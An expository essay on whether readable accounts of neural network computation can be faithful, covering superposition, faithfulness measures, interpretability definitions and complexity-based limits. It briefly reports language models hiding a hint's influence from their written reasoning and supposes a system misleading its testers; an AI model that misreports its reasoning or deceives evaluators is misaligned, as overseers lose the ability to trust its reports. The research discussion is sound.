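# Can any human-readable account of a neural network's computation be faithful?

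## Networks, traces and accounts in words

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by a rule that nobody wrote by hand. Its designers choose the general form of the rule. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large system, until the outputs suit the task. These networks write text and code, classify images and predict how proteins fold. Their developers can run them, copy them and look up any number in them, and still not know how the networks perform these tasks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to training, because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

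*Interpretability* research tries to close this gap. Researchers share their results mostly in words, such as a label for part of a network, a paragraph on how it adds two numbers, or a captioned diagram. An *account* is any such description of a network's computation, written for a person to read and understand. Networks compute with long lists of numbers, while people think in short texts and familiar concepts, so writing an account requires translation, which can drop or distort things. Whether translation must do this is an open question with philosophical and mathematical sides, and many experiments now bear on it.

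### From input to output

A neural network computes in layers. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its *activation*, and each position in the list is a *neuron*. To get the value of one neuron, the network multiplies every number from the layer before by a *weight*, adds up the products and, in most designs, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network computes new activations for each input.

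Most language models, the networks behind chatbots, are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to these lists in two steps, as Barez and colleagues explain. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small network processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

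Anyone who has a network's weights can record every product and sum it computes for one input. This record, called the *trace* of the run, is as accurate as any account could be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the "straightforward explanation" of an output. They point out that it is a formal, line-by-line proof that this network produces this output from this input.

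Nobody can use such a trace, though. Take a network with ten billion weights that uses each weight once per token. At one multiplication per second, a reader would need more than 300 years to work through the trace of a single token, and would learn only that the arithmetic was right. The next token would need a new trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a human-understandable explanation needs a readable format and a length that grows more slowly than the number of weights and does not depend on the number of inputs. The trace meets none of these requirements. The file of weights, with instructions for running it, covers every input, but its length grows in proportion to the network's size.

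### Three features in two neurons

Readers could cope with a long record of a network's computation by skipping to the parts that matter if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Some neurons do, such as those that detect curves in image networks. But neurons that stand for one thing seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example of a more typical neuron, which may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

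Researchers therefore look for *features*: properties of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations and not as a single neuron. A toy example from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, is small enough to follow by hand. A layer has two neurons, A and B, and must store three features, the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, each between 0 and 1. Each feature gets a direction in the plane, and the three directions stand 120 degrees apart:

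- red is (1, 0)
- green is (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue is (−0.5, −0.87)

To store a colour, the layer multiplies each direction by the amount of that colour and adds the results. The two neurons then hold

- A = red − 0.5 × green − 0.5 × blue
- B = 0.87 × green − 0.87 × blue

Neither neuron has a meaning of its own, and identifying a colour requires both values. Neuron A comes closest, since red lies along its axis, but it also falls by half a unit for full green or full blue. A value of 0.5 in neuron A can come from half-strength red alone or from full red together with full green. Neuron B is zero for any amount of red, and also for any equal mixture of green and blue.

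This is a *distributed representation*, a code that spreads each feature over many neurons and uses each neuron to represent many features. The layer also represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*.

A later layer can read a feature back by multiplying A and B by the two numbers of that feature's direction and adding the products. For red, the result is the true amount of red, minus half the green and half the blue. The unwanted part is called *interference*, and green and blue readings have the same form of it. ReLU then sets negative readings to zero. Here are the results for a few inputs.

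| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full red and full green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full red, green at 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| All three full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one colour is present, the reading is exact at any strength, because all the interference is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the same triangle. Two colours at full strength are each read at half strength. A weak green next to a strong red disappears from the readings, but a better method of reading the layer would find it, since Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the two numbers determine the colour uniquely as long as no more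 than two of the three features are present. When all three are present, no method can reliably recover the colour, because different colours can give the same activation. White gives the same activation as black, and a dark red (one third red, nothing else) gives the same activation as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds each of green and blue).

Rearranging the directions would not remove the interference. Shi and colleagues give d(d − m)/m as a lower limit for the total squared overlap between d unit-length directions in m dimensions. For three directions in a plane the limit is 1.5, which is exactly the total for the triangle.

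Training can produce such a code when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together and the network gains more from storing them than it loses to interference. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five artificial features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Large layers can store far more features this way, since the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

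It is less certain how far this applies to large language models, where Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. A neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which two neurons store one feature each, and the code is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, yet the features' directions remain perpendicular and do not interfere. With or without superposition, someone writing an account faces much the same practical difficulty, because the things worth naming are not the ones listed in the trace.

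### Faithful to what?

Suppose the colour layer and its readings are the entire network, and someone writes, "The network keeps a separate store for each of the three colours and passes each amount on unchanged." This description is clear, but whether it is accurate depends on what one compares.

An account has *behavioural faithfulness* to the extent that it predicts the same outputs as the network. The three-store account predicts the right output when at most one colour is present and the wrong one when two or three are, so its behavioural faithfulness depends on how often colours appear together. If each colour is independently at full strength with probability p and otherwise absent, the account fails on a fraction 3p² − 2p³ of inputs. That is about 3 inputs in 10,000 for p = 0.01, and half of all inputs for p = 0.5.

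The other comparison is of the steps between input and output. An account has *mechanistic faithfulness* to the extent that its steps match those inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory faithfulness. On their definition, the intermediate values that the explanation implies should closely match the network's activations at each layer, over a given set of inputs. The three-store account fails this test even where its predictions are right, because the network has two numbers where the account has three stores. As a result, someone who took neuron B for the green store and set it to zero on a pure green input would find that the green reading fell to a quarter of its original value and that the blue reading rose from zero to that same value.

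An account's *remainder* is the part of the computation it does not capture. For the three-store account, the remainder is everything that happens when colours meet.

A better account of this network is: "Each colour is represented by an arrow in a plane, and the three arrows are 120 degrees apart. The network scales each arrow by the amount of its colour, adds the scaled arrows, and outputs for each colour how far the sum extends along that colour's arrow, or zero if the sum points away from it." This account holds for every input, matches the network's actual steps, and leaves nothing out. A readable and faithful account is therefore possible in principle. It is less clear whether one is possible for networks with billions of weights, where the list of arrows might run to millions.

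Many readers would probably still prefer the account with three stores, because it is shorter and closer to what a person would build. Those qualities make it more *plausible*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that explains its decisions by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when its decision is correct and random punctuation marks when its decision is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust decisions explained by punctuation, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. Useful and convincing explanations can therefore be entirely unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees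 a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but false explanation, and believes that the explanation is the model's real reasoning.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text often reads well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers added a hint to the question. The models frequently based their answer on the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

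Researchers dispute the details of all these definitions, but rough versions are enough to state the problem. The trace is complete but unreadable. At the other extreme is a one-line description such as "this part detects French text". Can a text between these extremes be both understandable to a person and accurate? If so, which of the network's behaviour can it describe, and how precisely?

The last two clauses are part of the question, as the coin-toss example shows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision. They add that someone must also choose how to measure precision, and that the right choice depends on the purpose. Steering or monitoring a model may require less precision than giving a guarantee about a safety-critical system. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful interpretation will probably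 never be found, because an interpretation is an approximation and loses information by definition. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. The arrow account shows that "by definition" is too strong for very small networks. For large networks it is reasonable to expect some loss, and how much a shorter text must lose is partly a mathematical question.

### The picture that users see

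The same problem arises outside interpretability research, because AI products often show users a simplified picture of what the system is doing. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, call one version of this a *surrogate process*, a simpler formulation of the AI's process, reverse-engineered so that the user can understand and control it. In their example, a spreadsheet assistant uses a model to turn the user's request into program code, then translates the code into plain-language pseudocode, which the user edits to produce new code. Participants in a study found this helpful for understanding the code and finding mistakes.

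The pseudocode can describe the program accurately, but it contains no information about how the network came to write it, and a user could easily miss the difference.

The reasoning text of Claude, Anthropic's language model, goes through a similar step. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *extended thinking* feature, a different model writes the summary, and the model doing the thinking does not see it. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the thinking text by default, and developers have to request the summary. The summary resembles a surrogate process in Terry and colleagues' sense because it is a separately derived picture, but it is not quite one because it gives the user nothing to edit. It is also two steps away from the activations, because it summarises a text in which the thinking model may already have left out what drove its answer.

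Terry and colleagues argue that users often do not need the low-level details to have meaningful control. But they also describe a "Process Gulf" between people and AI systems, which reach results in different ways and use different representations. Surrogates can help to bridge this gulf, but Terry and colleagues warn that bridging it fully may never be possible without enormous advances in mechanistic interpretability.

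## What "interpretable" and "faithful" are supposed to mean

Machine-learning papers of the mid-2010s often called models interpretable or black boxes without defining either term. Lipton surveyed the literature in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) and concluded that researchers did not share an unwritten definition of interpretability either.

Lipton did find a common motive. People ask for an interpretation when they need to know something that a model's score on test data doesn't measure. For example, one model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

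### Four properties with one name

Lipton distinguishes four meanings of "interpretable". The small colour network, which stores red, green and blue in two neurons, shows how a network can be interpretable in one sense but not another.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The colour network needs twelve multiplications, so it passes. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton points out that human capacity limits the vagueness to a few orders of magnitude, and a network with billions of weights fails by any reasonable standard. So do many models usually considered more interpretable, such as long lists of rules and linear models with thousands of inputs. Decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, may pass or fail, because the whole tree can be too large to read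 while the path for any one input is short.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. For example, a node in a decision tree might be labelled "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The colour network is decomposable into directions but not into neurons. A part with an obvious label can still mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

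Lipton's *algorithmic transparency* concerns training. Training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution, but deep networks have no such guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined. It adopts Lipton's three kinds of transparency but applies algorithmic transparency to the mathematical process that turns input into output. Under that definition, any network with published weights is transparent, including deep networks, which Lipton's definition excludes.

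The fourth property is *post-hoc interpretability*, which means that someone can extract useful information from a finished model, such as a text, a picture or a list of similar cases, even if that information doesn't show how the model works. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and another explains its strategy. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so its text can sound right and have little to do with how the first model chose. Lipton adds that people are interpretable only in this sense, and that their explanations can mislead too. For example, admissions officers have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when journalists and social scientists traced those decisions to racial or gender discrimination.

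Lipton seems right to conclude that any claim about interpretability should first define the term, since a model can be easy to simulate and hard to decompose, or the reverse. Only post-hoc interpretation raises the question of faithfulness directly, because it produces an account separate from the model, which can be wrong. A model that a person can simulate is its own account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the steps inside a network, as a separate category because it aims to uncover structure that is already there. But its results are still accounts that people write after training, so they can be wrong too.

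### Whether anyone needs it

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, challenges the common belief that there is an important "black box problem". Defining an interpretable system as one that people can understand leaves open what "understand" means. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists what people might be supposed to understand: the prediction, the inner workings, or the reasons that justify the prediction. Krishnan stresses that causes differ from justifications; for example, someone who asks why a person gave a certain answer does not want to hear which neurons fired.

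*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) offers a partial remedy. It classifies kinds of interpretability by what one wants to explain and what one uses to explain it. An account of a network's computation explains its inner workings. Such an account can be completely faithful without giving any justification for the network's output, or it can reveal that there was none. The people affected may care more about the justification in criminal justice, health care and finance, which *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) singles out as sensitive settings.

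Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and that treating it as the goal mistakes one possible solution for the problem. A bank can check whether a model approves equally qualified men and women at the same rate by comparing its decisions, without explaining how the network reaches them. Entering the same patient with and without asthma would reveal even the flaw in the pneumonia model, although only someone who already suspected asthma would think to try it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such testing is limited because there are too many possible inputs to test them all, and because a system with aims of its own might mislead the people testing it.

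Krishnan, as quoted by Pedeferri, does not claim to have made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". Both arguments also concern whether people need accounts of networks, which is a separate question from whether a given account is accurate.

### From one explanation to another

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reply that networks have been explainable all along. On their diagnosis, the confusion comes from using the same words for explaining, understanding and interpreting. They take four models of explanation from the philosophy of science and apply each to a network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue:

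- A *deductive-nomological* explanation derives an event from laws and facts. The weights, the network's structure and the numbers in the image together entail the classification.
- An *inductive-statistical* explanation shows that something was probable. The training procedure and the 41,479 mammograms used in training make it likely that the network will agree with experts.
- A *causal-mechanical* explanation follows causes and their interactions, in this case signals passing between layers.
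- A *new mechanist* explanation lists parts and activities and shows how together they produce the result, from input to classification.

The deductive explanation is essentially the trace. A deduction with more premises is still a deduction, so Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity cannot make a network unexplainable. Complexity can make the explanation impossible to understand, since understanding depends on the reader as well as the text. Some philosophers object that an explanation nobody understands is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues answer that people can explain things they do not understand, and often do so while learning. This dispute over the word "explanation" matters little here, because both sides can agree that the trace exists and that nobody can read it.

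They define interpretation more usefully, as turning one explanation into another that a given person can understand more easily. This makes the question of faithfulness clear, because there are two explanations to compare.

Erasmus and colleagues describe several ways to make the change, and each can lose something. A *local* interpretation covers only some cases. Their example is a network that outputs the absolute value of a number, turning −3 into 3 and leaving 3 as it is. For positive inputs, "the output equals the input" is simpler and exactly right, but a reader who forgets the restriction will get inputs like −3 wrong.

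An *approximation* replaces the network with a similar model, often a decision tree trained on a large set of the network's inputs and outputs. A tree can imitate a network as closely as one likes, but a close imitation of a useful network tends to be very large. Limiting the tree's size makes it easier to read but less accurate.

An account can match a network's output on every input and still misdescribe how the network computes it. Suppose the absolute-value network has two neurons. One holds the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The other holds the input with its sign reversed if it is negative and zero otherwise. The output is their sum. The account "the network squares the number and takes the positive square root" gives the right output for every input, but for −3 the neurons hold 0 and 3, while the account has an intermediate value of 9. Erasmus and colleagues measure how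 close an approximation is by its outputs, so their measure cannot detect this mismatch. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli sees it as a general feature of explainable AI, a field that has put interpretability ahead of completeness and "even realism". Zerilli writes that the field's explanations are often easy to interpret but have no fuller explanation behind them that is faithful to how the network computes.

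### What the tests assume

Researchers nevertheless test explanations for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg looked for the definitions behind those tests and found three assumptions, which they describe but do not defend.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. If so, a method that explains two models differently when they make the same predictions must be unfaithful. The absolute-value network is a counterexample, because a program that squares a number and takes the square root makes the same predictions by different steps. A faithful method has to explain the two differently, so the assumption would wrongly classify it as unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg cite an experiment in which researchers trained networks to mimic another network's decisions but yield different explanations. Such a result counts against the explanations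 only if the trained networks also copied the original's reasoning.

The model assumption also implies that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. This consequence is more defensible because it needs only half of the assumption, that the same reasoning gives the same prediction. Checking predictions can therefore provide evidence against an account's steps, but cannot show that they are right.

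According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers who rely on it change an input slightly and check that the explanation barely changes. But the absolute-value network gives the same output for 0.01 and −0.01 by using a different neuron for each, so a faithful account of its steps has to change abruptly at zero.

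The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Heat maps, which colour the words or pixels that supposedly mattered most, rely on this assumption. To test a heat map, researchers erase the highlighted parts and check whether the decision changes. Even in the colour network, the inputs don't contribute independently. Adding full green to full red halves the red output, but adding full green to black leaves the red output at zero, so no single number can express how much green matters to the red output.

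Jacovi and Goldberg also want to keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone able to judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so human raters judge plausibility instead. The correct answers to a task are also a poor standard, because a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes too.

Given enough inputs, it is nearly always possible to find a case where a method fails one of the tests. Jacovi and Goldberg consider collecting such cases unproductive and suggest two ways to grade faithfulness instead. The first is by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for judging whether film reviews are positive but not for answering questions. The second is by region of the input, since a method might be reliable in some regions and not others. A local interpretation would then be safe to use as long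 as its limits are known. The proposal is sensible, but grading requires a scale, and they leave its exact form to future work.

### One explanation inside the network?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness could provide such a scale. It compares the values an account implies with the network's activations at each layer. For the absolute-value network, the account with two neurons implies the right pair of activations for every input, but the account with a square root does not.

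To apply the definition to a sentence like "This part detects French text", someone has to supply a rule for turning it into predicted activations, because the sentence doesn't specify any numbers. A loose enough rule could make many different sentences fit the activations, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) warns that lax rules may admit too many claims about what a network represents. The definition also doesn't measure readability, since the trace matches the activations perfectly without being readable.

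Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define faithfulness as a match with the network's *ur-explanation*, an idealised explanation of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They hold that this explanation is unique, that a trained network already contains it, and that the researcher's job is to uncover it. Without it, in their view, an account could be faithful only to the model's outputs.

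Their case rests on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice. First, networks make accurate predictions about data they were not trained on, which would be a miracle if their internal structures did not correspond to anything in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations do represent something, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were not close to the ur-explanation.

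This is a reasonable argument that a network which generalises well has some structure to find. It is less convincing for behaviour that does not depend on general structure, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. The argument also gives little support to the idea that only one explanation is right, because if two explanations both predict the activations, it supports both.

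In one account of the absolute-value network, the first neuron stores the positive part of the number and the second stores the negative part. In another, the two neurons jointly store the number's size, as their sum, and its signed value, as the first minus the second. For −3, the size is 3 and the signed value is −3, so the activations are 0 and 3, as in the first account. The two accounts name different quantities but match the network equally well on every input.

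Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that these are two wordings of one explanation. That would keep the explanation unique, but the ur-explanation would then be whatever all equivalent wordings have in common, and anyone writing an account would still have to choose one wording. They accept part of this when they argue that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. But the answer doesn't work when explanations contradict each other. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), starts from two published explanations of the same model that do.

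We can compare an account with the network's activations even if there is no one best way to describe them, because the activations exist either way. An account can match them more or less closely.

### One sentence, four comparisons

"More or less closely" leaves open what to compare, which inputs to test, and which measure to use. Suppose the account of the colour network is "The network copies the amount of red into neuron A and then outputs it." We can compare this account with the actual value of neuron A or with the red output. We can test it on inputs with a single colour at full strength, or on all eight combinations in which each colour is either at full strength or absent. The table shows its scores on three common measures, with the inputs in each set equally likely.

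| Compared with | Inputs | Correlation | Squared error removed | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | One colour at a time | 1 | 67% | 0.5 |
| Neuron A | All eight combinations | 0.82 | 0% | 1 |
| Red output | One colour at a time | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Red output | All eight combinations | 0.71 | −50% | 1 |

"Squared error removed" is the percentage by which the account's squared error is lower than the error from always guessing the average value. At 0 per cent the account does no better than guessing the average, and below zero it does worse.

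For one colour at a time, the account's predictions correlate perfectly with neuron A's values, because the neuron always equals 1.5 times the amount of red minus 0.5. A researcher who reported only the correlation could call the account completely faithful, while one who reported the largest error could say that it was off by half the full range of red. On the same inputs, the account predicts the red output without error, because ReLU removes the negative values. Across all eight colour combinations, measured by squared error, it predicts both the neuron and the output no better than a constant guess would.

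The sentence and the network are the same in every row, so "This account is faithful" is neither true nor false until someone specifies what the account should be faithful to, on which inputs, and by which measure.

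## How short an account can be before it must be wrong

The strictest behavioural standard requires an account to predict the network's output on every possible input. Some critics hold that no readable account of a complex model can meet it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) urges hospitals and courts to use models that people can follow from the start, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model meant to reproduce most of the opaque model's behaviour. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary.

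Rudin claims that an explanation written afterwards cannot perfectly match the model's reasoning. Most critics make a weaker objection, that such an explanation only approximates the model and matches its reasoning by chance, if at all. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* sets out this weaker objection before answering it.

Rudin's argument depends on whether "equal" means that two programs give the same output for every input or that they have the same text. Suppose a network with a million weights outputs the absolute value of any number. "Remove the minus sign, if there is one" gives the same outputs and is far shorter than the list of weights. Rudin is right that nobody would then need the network, but the explanation isn't wrong. A short account must be wrong somewhere only if the function has no short description.

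### The shortest description

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function or a piece of text is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes or prints it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of "01" repeated a million times. This string is two million characters long, but one line of code can print it. A random string of that length almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

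The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. An account in English also fits the definition if there is a fixed rule for turning its text into predictions. Plain English text takes seven bits per character.

A function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The file of a network's weights is one such program, so its length sets an upper limit, but the shortest program may be far shorter. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) argues that explanations must lose more detail as models gain weights, because people can absorb only so much information from an explanation. This follows if the function becomes more complex as weights are added, but the function may not. The paper also cites the hypothesis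 that a large network contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone.

Most functions have no short description, which can be proved by counting. Ten binary inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A function can output yes or no for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, or about 10³⁰⁸. There is one description of length zero, two of length one, four of length two and so on, which makes 2¹⁰¹ − 1, or about 10³⁰, descriptions of up to 100 bits (about 14 characters of text). Each describes at most one function, so fewer than one in 10²⁷⁷ of these functions has an exact description this short.

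Allowing some mistakes hardly helps a short description. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, calculates the probability that any short description agrees with a random function on at least three quarters of its inputs. For a function of ten bits and a description of 100 bits, Rao's method puts this probability below 1 in 10²⁵. Rao wrongly extends the result to descriptions almost as long as the full table of answers. A description that stores 60 per cent of the table and gives the more common of the remaining answers everywhere else is wrong on at most 20 per cent of inputs. The proof works only for descriptions up to about 18 per cent of the table's length.

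Trained networks are not random functions, though. They do well on inputs they were not trained on. Training could not achieve this if the answers to some inputs carried no information about the others, as in a random function. Trained networks are also much smaller than a table of their answers. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a table with a yes-or-no answer for each would need 2⁷⁸⁴ bits. A network with a million 8-bit weights produces all the answers from 8 million bits. Any network that accepts inputs of this size and fits on a computer belongs to the tiny minority of functions with descriptions much shorter than their tables.

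A description can be much shorter than the table and still be far too long to read. Even a small language model with 7 billion weights, stored at four bits per weight, is 28 billion bits long, which would take about seven years to read day and night by Suzuki and Wang's figures. Describing the function it computes might require nearly all of those bits or only a small fraction of them, and the counting argument cannot show which.

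### A mistake somewhere

Rao turns Rudin's argument into a theorem by comparing complexities. For each complexity limit k, Rao's *error function* gives the smallest error possible for an account within that limit. This error never rises as k increases, and it reaches zero by the time k equals the model's complexity.

According to the theorem, any account significantly simpler than the model gives a different output on at least one input. If the account agreed with the model on every input, its program would compute the model's function and be shorter than the shortest program that does so, which is impossible.

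How much one wrong output matters depends on how error is measured. *Worst-case error* is the largest error on any input. Every account simpler than the model has a worst-case error above zero. But if the model answers only yes or no, this error is the same whether the account is wrong about one input or all of them.

*Average error* weights each input by how often it occurs. Rao claims that it too must be above zero for every simpler account, but this is false when some inputs never occur. Suppose the first of the ten input bits is always 0 in practice. A model answers no whenever this bit is 0, and otherwise looks up its answer in a table of 512 random bits. Such a model nearly always has a complexity of around 512 bits. "The answer is always no" is a much simpler account, and its average error is zero because the inputs for which it is wrong never occur.

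Rao's proof treats this case separately. It replaces the model with a simpler one that gives the same output on every input that occurs, then assumes that a short correction would restore the original. In the example, the correction is the table of 512 random bits, which accounts for nearly all of the model's complexity.

If every input occurs occasionally, the average error of a simpler account cannot be exactly zero, but it can be tiny. Someone who needs a guarantee should still care about the worst case, since an input that never occurred in testing may occur later.

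Rao also argues that the length of an explanation of a smooth function, one whose output changes gradually with its inputs, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao divides the space of inputs into boxes and records one output for each. With ten boxes along each side, three inputs need 1,000 boxes and 100 inputs need 10¹⁰⁰. Other descriptions may be shorter, so this gives only an upper limit on the length required. Rao also claims a lower limit for every smooth function, which cannot be right, because a function that always outputs 5 is smooth and can be described in one line. Such a limit can hold only for the smooth functions that are hardest to describe.

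The same construction can need fewer boxes for real data, which often vary in fewer ways than the number of inputs suggests. If 1,000 measurements always lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the number of boxes grows with the surface's ten dimensions rather than with all 1,000.

Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, human-readable explanations and negligible error all at once. The theorem supports this if "negligible" means no error on any input, but it doesn't show that a readable account must often be wrong.

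### Four conditions that conflict

Suzuki and Wang bring in how well the AI performs. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold:

- The environment is complex, so that even with the input given, it takes a long program to produce the right output.
- The AI performs well, meaning that it gives the right output a high probability.
- People can interpret the explanation, which requires at least that it is short.
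- The explanation is completely faithful.

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation "completely faithful" if a fixed program, given the explanation, can calculate the AI's probability for any output to any desired precision. Identifying the AI uniquely is not enough, because a serial number would do that. The standard is behavioural, but they note that it also covers the steps inside the network if the internal values count as part of the output.

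For an input x and its right output y, they prove that

loss + length + 2 log(length + 1) ≥ complexity of y given x + c

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the AI gives to y, so it is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for a quarter. The length is the explanation's length in bits, and c is a constant.

The proof constructs a program that prints y. The program uses the explanation to calculate the AI's probabilities, then uses a label to identify y. The label comes from a standard code that gives likelier outputs shorter labels, and its length in bits is about equal to the loss. The explanation and the label together produce y, so apart from some bookkeeping they cannot be shorter than the shortest program that prints y. If that shortest program is 1,000 bits long and the AI gives y a probability of one half, the label takes about one bit and the explanation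 has to supply nearly all of the other 999.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people who want capable AI in complex environments must give up completely faithful explanations and should explain only the parts that matter for their purpose. The advice may be good, but the inequality supports it less than they suggest.

One reason is that the inequality applies to one input at a time. A program can always produce an output by containing a copy of it, so the complexity of y is never much greater than the length of y. For a 300-word answer, the inequality can require an explanation of roughly 300 words, which is easy to read. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the longest explanation for any single input, but this raises the requirement only to the length of the longest output. A complete description of a language model is surely longer,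 but the inequality doesn't prove it. The requirement is much stricter if the output includes the internal values, because the explanation must then determine every number in the trace.

Good performance must also mean a low loss, not just the lowest possible loss. Suppose an AI has to predict 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. The best it can do is treat every sequence as equally likely, and that description of what it does is short and completely faithful. Nearly all the sequences are complex, but the inequality still holds because the loss is 1,000 bits. The four conditions conflict only when outputs are complex yet predictable, as when a system has memorised arbitrary facts.

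The constant, c, depends on the program that interprets the explanation. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, c lowers the requirement by at least three times that program's length. This reduction is small if explanations are computer code, but a program that could turn ordinary English into exact probabilities would have to contain a great deal of knowledge about language and the world. If it took up a billion bits, the inequality would require nothing for outputs shorter than about three billion bits. Human readers also bring a lot of knowledge to a text, so they can learn a lot from a short one.

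Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is, but they expect the complexity to be high because computers generated text poorly until large language models arrived.

### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make a similar argument by comparing two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules, applied in order of importance, are enough never to lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for judging a Go position at a glance, although people have long tried to write one in instruction books. They describe the rules for judging Go positions as heavy-tailed, meaning that someone who has learned any small number of them would still gain a lot from the rest.

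Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of any system with broad human abilities, because much of what people know doesn't follow from any general principle. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. Networks that recognise images also have to store a lot of such information. By 2019, researchers could shrink these networks to about 100,000 adjustable numbers but not easily any further, and the smaller networks were no more readable. Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that a few summary quantities could describe a brain the way temperature and pressure describe a gas, because brain cells, unlike atoms, may not be interchangeable.

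The training procedure is much easier to understand. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and lecturers teach this code to students. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people understand how networks learn far better than they understand the resulting networks, and recommend that neuroscientists concentrate on learning and development.

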